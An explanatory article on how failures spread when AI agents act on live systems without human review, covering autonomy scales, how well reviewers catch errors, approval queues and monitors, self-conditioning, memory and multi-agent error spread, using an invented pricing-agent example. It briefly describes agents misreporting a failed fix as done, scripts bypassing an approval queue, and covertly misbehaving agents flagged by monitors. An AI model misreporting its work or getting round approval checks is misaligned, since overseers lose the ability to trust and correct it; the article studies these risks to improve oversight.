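# How failures spread when autonomous agents act on live systems without human review

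## Systems that advise and systems that act

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal. Businesses use agents to write code, change records in databases, configure servers, set prices and send orders to markets. Some only propose an action, and a person decides whether it happens. Others act directly on systems that people are using, without anyone checking each action first. When an unchecked agent makes a mistake, it can affect the agent's later decisions, other programs that read the same data, and customers who act on what they see.

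Automation that acts without asking is much older than AI. Most recent agents, though, run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and can do work without step-by-step instructions. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), until the last couple of years AI models were available to the public mainly as question-and-answer chatbots, but products such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code now run code, manage files and finish tasks across several applications.

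Definitions of "agent" vary slightly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions within some environment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines it as an AI system with tools for acting, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Neither definition specifies whether a person checks an action before the system takes it, so that distinction needs separate terms.

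Live state is the current data and settings of a system in use, where changes affect real users at once. The price in an online shop's database is live state, but a copy of that price in a test database or draft spreadsheet is not. An advisory system proposes actions that a person accepts or rejects. The term as used here doesn't cover the "recommenders" that show shoppers products they might like. Engineers have also called advisory systems decision aids, which *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, describes as systems that narrow a decision to a few alternatives or suggest a preferred one. Human review is a person's decision on a particular action before that action takes effect.

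### Approving, watching and leaving the agent alone

The common phrase "a human in the loop" is too broad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses it for any approach in which people take an active part in a system's operation, whether they make decisions, validate output, give feedback or label data. A company could therefore truthfully claim to have a human in the loop even if nobody approved any of the system's actions.

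An agent can operate under three arrangements. In human review, a person approves each action before it takes effect. In monitoring, the agent acts at once while a person watches and may interrupt. In unattended operation, no person is involved until the task ends or someone happens to look at the results. The difference between review and monitoring is easy to underestimate. Someone monitoring an agent can stop its next action, but not the one she has just seen, because it has already taken effect.

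Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but as they gain experience, they move from reviewing actions toward monitoring the agent. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share had passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions (a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent, not a retreat from oversight. That seems plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive.

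The figures for agents that other firms build on Anthropic's models are harder to interpret. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single uses of a tool by an agent, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", which includes both review and monitoring. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic can't see everything its customers' systems do after an agent acts, so some agents that look unattended may have a reviewer at a later stage. Human involvement fell as the work got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. One explanation Anthropic offers is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

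### Scales of automation

Engineers defined levels between manual and automatic work long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never intended the levels as guidance for designers. The table condenses a later, plain wording of the levels from the FAA chapter and adds a last column showing who decides before the action takes effect.

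| Level | What the system does | Who decides beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A person |
| 2–4 | Offers all the alternatives (2), a few (3) or one (4) | A person |
| 5 | Carries out the action once a person approves | A person |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A person, but only by objecting in time |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs a person: always (7), on request (8), or only if the system judges it necessary (9) | Nobody |
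| 10 | Acts with no human intervention | Nobody |

Levels 2 to 5 describe advisory systems. At level 6, the system no longer needs approval and acts unless a manager vetoes the action within a set period. If the manager is at lunch when that period runs out, the action goes ahead without the manager's review. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises designers to stop at level 4, where the system only suggests a preferred action.

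A single scale of automation doesn't show which part of a task the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates automation into four types, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A pricing program might collect and analyse sales figures without human help but leave the choice of price to a manager. Removing the manager would change only how the price is chosen and applied, not the quality of the program's analysis.

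Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents, each named for the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model and tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- With the user as operator, the agent suggests search queries and summaries while the user does the planning, and it carries out no suggestion of its own without approval.
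- With a collaborator, the two divide the plan between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- With a consultant, the agent leads and asks for preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but has no direct control.
- With an approver, the agent comes to the user only when something blocks it, such as a login page, or when an action needs a sign-off.
- With an observer, the agent writes the whole report alone. The user can read the activity logs and has one control, an emergency off-switch.

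*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, presents Feng and colleagues' scale alongside a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the role of the AI. The two scales use "consultant" differently. In Morris and colleagues' scale, it means an AI that takes a substantive part when a human calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the human and the agent is in charge. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' scale to rate the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves.

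At the approver level of the five-level scale, the user can specify beforehand which actions need approval, and the agent takes all others without review. The same agent may therefore need approval for refunds but not for price changes. The observer level covers both an agent monitored by someone ready to shut it off and one whose logs nobody reads. The scale doesn't distinguish these cases because it describes what the design permits, and whether anyone is monitoring the agent depends on staffing.

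Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, and would probably do little damage. Agents that run unattended with tools that change live state are more worrying. The paper's running example, a draft report, carries less risk because a bad paragraph harms nobody until somebody relies on it. Feng and colleagues think the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but see a better case for using them in closed environments, where the consequences can't reach the outside world.

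### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) gives separate meanings to "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a bug or a wrong entry in a table, and it can lie dormant until something activates it. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. With an agent, that means a wrong action or a wrong value that the agent relies on. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service.

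An imaginary online shop sells mugs for 7 euros each and 84 euros for a case of twelve. One table in its database wrongly lists the case at 7 euros. This fault has no effect until the shop reprices its mugs. A pricing program then reads the table and computes a price of 7 euros for a case, which is an error. The error becomes a failure if the website shows that price and a customer orders a case, because the shop must either lose 77 euros or cancel the order and let the customer down.

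Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's state into an external part, which its users can perceive, and an internal part, which they can't, and they point out that many errors never reach the external part. With an advisory system, a person can catch an error before it reaches customers. The 7-euro case appears in a list of proposals, a manager strikes it out, and the shop's customers never see it. Whether this counts as a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The list is the service the manager receives, so for the manager a bad proposal is already a failure of the adviser, even though customers are unaffected. An adviser can therefore be wrong many times a day while the shop's prices stay right, provided the manager notices.

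If nobody notices an error, the trouble may spread beyond one customer. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a repeating chain in which an active fault produces an error, the error propagates until it becomes a failure, and the failure causes a fault somewhere else. For example, the pricing program's wrong output becomes a wrong input to the program that orders new stock. Failure propagation is the process by which one error causes further errors or damage in later steps, other agents or other systems. When each failure also makes further failures more likely, engineers call this a cascade.

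### An invented example: the price-setting agent

Suppose the mug shop has a large catalogue and an agent that sets its prices. The agent makes 600 price changes an hour and 1% of them are wrong, which is one wrong change every ten minutes on average. A change is wrong if the owner would have refused the new price had she known the facts. These figures are illustrative and don't estimate the error rate of any real agent.

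In the advisory version, the agent puts its 600 changes an hour into a queue, and a manager accepts or rejects each one. The website keeps showing the old price until she accepts a new one. Six of the proposals each hour are wrong, and customers see only the wrong prices she accepts. But the 594 correct changes also have to wait for her review. A single manager who reviews the changes one at a time has six seconds for each, so it is unclear how many of the 6 errors she would catch. The FAA chapter advises against decision aids where there is too little time to act on a decision.

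In the acting version, the owner removes the queue and gives the agent permission to write to the price database. The model, the data and the 1% error rate stay the same. Each change now takes effect at once, so all 6 wrong prices an hour go live, or 48 over an eight-hour day. Some will do no harm because nobody looks at the product before the price changes again, but that depends on luck, whereas in the advisory version it depended on the manager.

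Customers also respond to the prices. If a reviewer rejects a proposed price of 7 euros for a case of mugs, it has no effect outside the review queue. Once the same price is on the website, customers place orders, which trigger payments, packing and delivery. Correcting the price afterwards does not cancel those orders.

Finally, an agent that acts bases its next decision on data that its last one changed. The sales records now show cases of mugs selling at an extraordinary rate, and nothing in them marks the cause as a mistake. An agent that sets prices from recent sales may treat the rush as evidence that deep discounts work and start cutting the price of bowls. If the agent only advised, a rejected price would never enter the sales records, so it couldn't mislead the agent later. Because the acting agent writes part of those records, its mistakes can make them unreliable, and the 1% figure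 is safe to assume only while the records are sound.

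## What human review adds and where it fails

The case for keeping a reviewer rests on four premises:

- A reviewer catches some of the agent's errors before they take effect.
- She knows things that the agent doesn't, such as a discount the owner promised to a regular customer.
- She can approve only so many actions an hour, which limits how fast the agent can do damage.
- Every action waits for her, so someone may notice a fault before the agent repeats it.

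If these premises hold, removing the reviewer lets more wrong actions through, and faster. Failures then spread further, because customers respond only to errors that have reached live state. But the premises can fail separately. For example, a manager who approves everything without reading it catches no errors but still slows the agent down.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, which participants readily noticed. In the other two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned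 participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rarely realized they had missed one, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only seven participants were advanced. Success varied even more by task than by skill, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so reviewers don't catch a fixed share of errors.

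People who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time was probably spent on the repair itself, so the difference may not mean that more time makes for better review.

A recent failure seems to make reviewers more attentive, at least briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, too few to trust the exact figure. If the effect is real, review would work less well when the agent is reliable, because at an error rate of 1% a reviewer sees 99 correct proposals for every wrong one.

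Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Early research on it dealt mostly with aviation. In one experiment, every pilot followed a false automated alert to shut down an engine, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

Circumstances can strengthen or weaken the bias. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to make people think before accepting an answer, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. In their experiment with 199 participants, this reduced overreliance, although explaining the AI's answer had not, but participants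 disliked the versions that worked best. Most of this research concerns people judging single suggestions, and Jarmak warns that researchers have rarely tested whether the findings apply to agents that take long series of actions.

### Knowledge the agent lacks

Sometimes a reviewer recognises a mistake because she knows something that nobody told the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists context, preferences and expertise among the things people add when they supervise agents that operate computers. It cites studies of three such systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which people and agents together did better than agents alone.

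This knowledge is especially useful when the agent's permissions allow something the user never wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task. For example, the mug shop's agent may have permission to change any price, but the manager knows the owner wanted to discount only last year's stock.

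People can pass on some of what they know before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Some wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete. Others drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces. An agent that works without review can have such instructions too. But the developers couldn't always predict how much detail an agent would need, and a reviewer who sees a mistake can supply the fact the agent was missing.

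A reviewer can stop a harmful action only if she can see what is about to happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts inadequate user review as a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, some of which also belong to the first group, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

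*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of 80 volunteers, uses as its baseline a "conventional" approval screen that leaves out the action's details, the relevant policy, the earlier actions and the consequences. A manager who saw only "Change the price of item 4012?" could not use her knowledge of the business to judge the request. Reading the finished work may not help either, because the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

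Reviewers also sometimes know less than they need to. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about releasing a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had read every line and still admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

### People who only watch

Monitoring an agent instead of reviewing its actions in advance removes the wait, but people are bad at watching automation that usually works. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current condition. This leaves them least prepared for the rare, difficult cases in which they have to step in.

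Later researchers called the resulting drop in performance the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes in advance. When the device failed near the end of the session, considerably fewer controllers noticed a conflict than when they did the whole job by hand. Experience and practice don't seem to prevent this kind of complacency, though it falls sharply when the automation's reliability varies over time.

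Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent does less of the work herself, so she gradually loses the skill to judge it, and a stream of approval requests tires her out. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour plans that are easy to skim.

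One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

The evidence that supervising agents erodes skill is weaker than the evidence that attention fades. Some of it is self-reported, and the brain-activity study that Mitchell and colleagues cite looked at people writing essays with a language model. Bainbridge was writing about industrial process control, and Jarmak notes that applying her argument to software agents is an analogy that no measurements support. As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the overseer catches, which could also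 provide some of the missing measurements.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored their agents in real time, and most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave their agents small, quick tasks and could check the results afterwards. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, and all of them were describing their own habits. Someone whose job is to watch a pricing agent all day might behave differently, but she might still find it hard to correct the agent partway through a task. One developer said that redirecting a running agent didn't get it back on track, so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

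The developers mostly checked the agent's work after it had finished, rather than monitoring it along the way. This still counts as human review if the code isn't yet in use. But they took shortcuts by judging the work from the agent's plan, skimming the output, trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas and treating passing tests as proof that the code was right. A reviewer who relies on passing tests would miss every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

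Scrutiny can fade among regular reviewers too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in people's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

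Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality directly. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of their work and comment on it less. The median wait for a review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. They suggest that pull requests spent longer in a queue and then got less active inspection.

### Six seconds per price

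The mug shop's manager faces the same conflict between speed and care. Suppose that she spends six seconds on each of the agent's 600 hourly proposals and still catches 70% of the 6 wrong ones. Then 1.8 wrong prices an hour go live instead of 6, or about 14 in an eight-hour day instead of 48. That would be a large improvement, but 70% may be generous. If she did only as well as the participants who looked for silent defects, about 3.6 wrong prices an hour would get through. (Checking prices is a very different task from checking code, so this is no more than a warning about the assumption.)

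She will also reject some correct prices. If she rejects 2% of the 594 correct proposals each hour, that is about 12, nearly three times the 4.2 errors she catches. Whether her review is worthwhile depends on how much more a wrong price costs the shop than an old price that stays up a little longer.

The agent proposes 600 changes an hour. At one minute per review, the shop needs ten reviewers to keep up. If it has only one, the queue grows by 540 proposals an hour. By the end of an eight-hour day, 4,320 are waiting, enough for another 72 hours of review, and many of the prices will be out of date before anyone reads them. The manager will be under pressure to review faster, and the owner will be under pressure to let more changes through without the manager's review.

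The shop could instead show her only the riskiest changes. At a minute each, she could review 60 an hour. To match the 4.2 errors she catches by hurrying through everything, those 60 would have to include at least 70% of the wrong prices. A random 60 would include only 0.6 wrong prices on average, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the shop picks out the risky changes.

Some evidence suggests that having people review only selected cases can work. Jarmak reports an experiment by Kale and colleagues on agents that misbehave covertly, in which people saw only the cases an automatic monitor had flagged. This improved detection by about 15% over having people oversee everything, at a false alarm rate (the share of correct actions that the monitor flags) of 1%. The result comes from one artificial setting. In the shop, any wrong price the monitor missed would go live without review.

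### Rejections that arrive too late

Human review stops an error only if the agent waits for the answer. Jarmak describes a race condition in which the agent asks for approval but keeps working. By the time a rejection arrives, the agent has already taken other actions that depend on the pending one.

Suppose the shop requires approval for any price cut of more than half and lets the agent make all other changes without it. At 10:00 the agent asks to cut the case of mugs from 84 euros to 7. While it waits, it treats the new price as settled. At 10:05 it reprices a gift set that contains a case of mugs and a 200-euro coffee machine, from 284 euros to 207. That cut is about 27%, so it needs no approval. At 10:30 the manager rejects the 7-euro price. The case of mugs never appears on the website at 7 euros, but for 25 minutes customers have been able to buy the gift set for 77 euros too little.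 Her rejection doesn't correct the gift set's price, and she may not know that it changed.

While the agent waits for an answer, pausing only the actions that depend on the pending one would be better than stopping all work. At 600 changes an hour, stopping everything for half an hour would hold up 300 changes, nearly all of them correct and most of them unrelated to mugs. Pausing only the dependent actions requires a record of what depends on what. In the shop, that record would have to show that the gift set's price includes the price of a case of mugs.

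According to Jarmak, designers have to specify what pauses (the single action, the agent's whole course of work, or every agent), which later actions are blocked during the pause, and what ends it. They also have to decide how the system rejects outdated approvals. If a manager approves a 10:00 proposal at 15:00, after the supplier has raised its prices, the price she approves may no longer make sense.

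A rejection must also be able to stop the action. Jarmak audited an approval queue she had built and found scripts that could bypass it when a component was missing. She also cites a 2022 study by Green, which compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers and concluded that people generally couldn't perform the oversight functions the policies assigned them. In 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital watched its losses grow but couldn't stop them.

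### Replacing the reviewer with a timer

Suppose the shop holds every proposal for half an hour and then puts it into effect unless somebody objects, but gives nobody the job of reading the proposals. The shop would keep the benefits of review that come from delay alone. It would lose the error checking and the knowledge of the business, which depend on a reviewer who reads carefully, can see the likely effects and understands the business.

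A program could enforce the limit on the rate of action without anyone reading the changes. If it released 60 changes an hour and discarded the rest, only 0.6 wrong prices would go live each hour instead of 6. But the share of wrong prices would still be 1%, and the shop would lose nine-tenths of the agent's useful work. The shop could get the same result by running the agent at a tenth of its speed.

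A timer that delays actions also gives people time to notice a fault, even without a careful reviewer, but someone has to notice it before the first wrong action takes effect. Suppose a damaged supplier file starts producing 100 wrong price proposals an hour at 9:00. If a clerk spots the bad file at 9:20, about 33 wrong prices are waiting and none are live, so the shop can discard them all. Without the timer, all 33 would already be on the website.

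Suppose nobody spots the file, and the first sign of trouble is a burst of strange orders 20 minutes after the first wrong price goes live. The orders arrive at 9:50 with the timer and at 9:20 without it. About 33 wrong prices are live by then in either case, so the timer only delays the damage.

A manager who approves everything unread gives the shop little more than the timer does, at the cost of her salary. She may also do some harm, because others will assume someone has checked the prices. Jarmak similarly argues that when reviewers can't see the relevant evidence or can't stop the action, putting their names on a decision makes it look legitimate without reducing the risk.

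## How errors build up within one agent's work and pass between agents

When an agent works without review, nobody corrects its bad steps along the way. The simplest estimate of how these errors build up assumes that every step has the same chance of going wrong, independent of the others.

### The chance of a flawless run

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before it. Then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The mug shop's agent makes 100 price changes in ten minutes, so by this estimate about 37% of ten-minute stretches pass without a wrong price. The chance of a full hour without one is about 0.2%.

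If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, 0.5% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of ending 100 steps with none rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. To reach 90%, the agent would have to repair about nine errors in ten. These figures are optimistic, because repairing a price doesn't cancel the orders customers have already placed.

The formula also gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. The paper offers the formula only as an illustration, since it assumes that accuracy stays constant and that any error ruins the task.

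Many errors don't ruin the task. A wrong price for mugs doesn't affect the price of bowls unless the agent uses one to set the other. A bookkeeping agent that carries a balance from line to line fits the formula better, because one error makes every later balance wrong. For the shop, the number of wrong prices and how long they stay up matter more than whether the agent made any errors during the hour.

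Errors can also come in clumps. Suppose half of the agent's 100-step tasks use clean supplier files, on which it never errs, and half use messy files, on which it gets 2% of steps wrong. It still gets 1% of steps wrong overall, but about 57% of its tasks are now flawless, instead of the 37% expected if every step had the same 1% chance of error. The owner therefore can't tell from an average error rate how often a run goes wrong, or how badly.

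Agents also recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors to see whether recovering from one helps an agent with the next. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type, and from 47.5% when the types differed. Practice may not explain the higher rate for errors of the same type, because an agent that recovers from both may have met a type that is easy to recover from. An agent that recovers from one error can still fail the task because of another that it leaves unresolved.

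### Errors that make further errors more likely

A language model chooses its next action based on its context, which includes the task and a record of its actions so far. If the record contains mistakes, the model may make more of them. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and designed a simple task to measure it.

In one experiment, models received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. The words then arrived one at a time, and the model had to keep a running total of their numbers. This takes no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

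To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Even with an error-free record, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record reduces accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors. Length affected larger models less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record. But planted errors made these models less accurate too.

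Through self-conditioning, one error by an agent can lead to more. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pricing agent gets 1% of prices wrong until its first mistake and 5% wrong from then on. Its chance of making 100 changes without an error is still 37%, because the error rate rises only after the first mistake. But the average number of wrong prices in 100 changes rises from 1 to about 2.5. The simple formula can therefore give the right chance of an error-free run and still understate how many errors to expect.

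When Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before each answer, a mode known as "thinking", their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues concluded that thinking fixes self-conditioning.

Later work suggests that this was too general. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on 8 tasks in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, with failed attempts in their context. Performance fell most in small models, but the most advanced ones also got worse. Telling a model that the earlier attempt was wrong didn't generally stop it from repeating similar errors. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, got steadily worse when it had to keep revising its own answer. The results may differ from the running-total experiment because a failed attempt contains a line of reasoning that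 a model can follow again, while a wrong total gives it little to imitate.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested whether models that would normally get a problem right are protected from being misled by earlier wrong answers. It compared each model's accuracy on spatial reasoning problems with and without two earlier wrong answers in the conversation. If models were protected, the problems they usually solved should have remained the easiest for them. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem without the errors was almost unrelated to its accuracy with them (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 would mean an identical order). The correlation was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73), so the problems these two found easier without the errors mostly remained easier with them. These correlations don't show how far accuracy fell.

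Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic agent work, because people can disagree about whether a given step was right. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent tests and looked for agents that repeated their mistakes until they failed the task. They estimated that this happened in roughly 20% of failures in GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% in ALFWorld (a simulated household). These figures are only rough, because an agent may repeat an action for reasons other than self-conditioning.

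One remedy is to remove earlier mistakes from the model's context. In the running-total task, models did better when the researchers kept only the most recent turns. (Asking models to recheck their work gave mixed results, partly because rechecking introduced new errors.) But without its earlier actions in context, a pricing agent has no record of why they failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) raises this problem for agents built on small models, which tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It instead proposes keeping the error message in the context and preventing the model from producing that exact call again.

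### Records that don't match live state

Hiding a mistake creates another problem if the mistake changed live state, because the record may be the only sign that something still needs repair. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They had two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each take over a task that another model had left unfinished.

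The task was to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or a venue in each square. The researchers stopped 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, saved the state of the grid, and let the new model continue from there with different versions of the record. They checked up to three squares that still needed a correct value, usually including the one with the wrong value.

When a note in the record identified the error and gave the correct value, the new model got 66% of these squares right, compared with 51% when the note contained nothing useful. When the researchers instead rewrote the record so that the first agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one, the score fell to 44%, from 50% with the original record. Both records showed the correct value, but only the note made clear that somebody still had to enter it.

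The comparison is imperfect because the note came as a message from the user, which may carry more weight than the record of an earlier action. Most continuations also used all 24 steps they were allowed, so some of the difference may come from models running out of steps.

A second experiment varied the live state as well as the record. The tasks took place in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications, and the researchers stopped each run just after the agent changed a database. They then kept or undid the change, and made the record show either success or failure. The table shows how often the next model completed the whole task.

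| What the record reports | Change is in the database | Change is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 49% | 28% |
| Failure | 38% | 45% |

The accurate record had better results in both columns. The same pattern appeared in most of the eight models that Pakhomov and colleagues eventually tested, but it met their confidence threshold in only six.

The researchers created these mismatches themselves, so the results don't show how often records are wrong in ordinary use. In the grid task, however, agents also produced mismatches on their own. In 393 of the 1,074 runs in which the agent declared the task finished, the final grid contained a wrong value that the record confirmed as set. The confirmation correctly showed that the value had been entered, but not that it was the right value. In AppWorld, all 72 changes recorded as successful were in the database.

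An agent can therefore pass on an error when it hands over its work, even if the next agent is a better model. Suppose the mug shop's night agent tries to restore the price of a case of mugs to 84 euros, but the change fails. If its summary lists the price as corrected, the morning agent has no reason to check it, and the case stays on sale for 7 euros. Reporting the failed attempt would make the night agent's work look worse, but the morning agent would know that the price still needed correcting.

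### Memory carried into later runs

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's short-term memory, which is its context, from its long-term memory, which is usually a database the agent searches. To save space in the context, many systems drop the oldest text, which may include an instruction the owner gave at the start. Searches of long-term memory can return the wrong entry or one that contradicts the model's existing knowledge.

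Long-term memory can also preserve an error after it has been corrected elsewhere. If the pricing agent sees the rush for 7-euro cases and stores the lesson "deep discounts sell mugs", that lesson will remain after the owner corrects the price. Next month the agent may retrieve it and discount the bowls, even though the original mistake no longer exists anywhere else in the shop's systems.

A stored lesson can cause failures even when it is true. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) examined tasks on practice websites that agents completed without stored lessons but failed with them. Sometimes a lesson distracted the agent from the user's request. At other times the agent drew a conclusion without checking it, for example by assuming that an item existed because a lesson suggested it should. Distraction accounted for 45% of these failures on shopping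 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79% with the smaller Qwen3-32B. On map tasks, premature conclusions accounted for half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures of this kind. These percentages cover only cases where memory did harm, so they don't show whether memory helps or hurts overall.

### A model of how a false claim spreads

Several agents often share a job. One might plan the work, another carry it out and a third check it. If the planner leaves out a task or assigns it to the wrong agent, the work can go wrong before the other agents start. Any agent may also accept a false claim in another agent's message as fact.

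Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this process with a model similar to those used for epidemics. It follows a single false claim, such as "a case of mugs costs 7 euros". An agent has adopted the claim if its output repeats it as true or depends on it. The model uses three quantities:

- s is the probability that a particular agent has adopted the claim in a given round of messages. Each agent has its own s, and the average over all agents is the claim's coverage.
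- β, the transmission probability, is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it on to an agent that reads its messages, in one round.
- δ, the recovery rate, is the share of an agent's probability of holding the claim that disappears each round, through forgetting, self-correction or outside checks.

For agent i, the probability in the next round is:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))]

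The part before the plus sign covers an agent that had already adopted the claim and hasn't recovered, and the rest covers an agent that newly adopts it. The chance of new adoption depends on each agent j whose messages agent i reads. The chance that j does not pass the claim on is 1 − β · sⱼ(t). Multiplying these chances together (the ∏ sign) gives the chance that no agent passes it on, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

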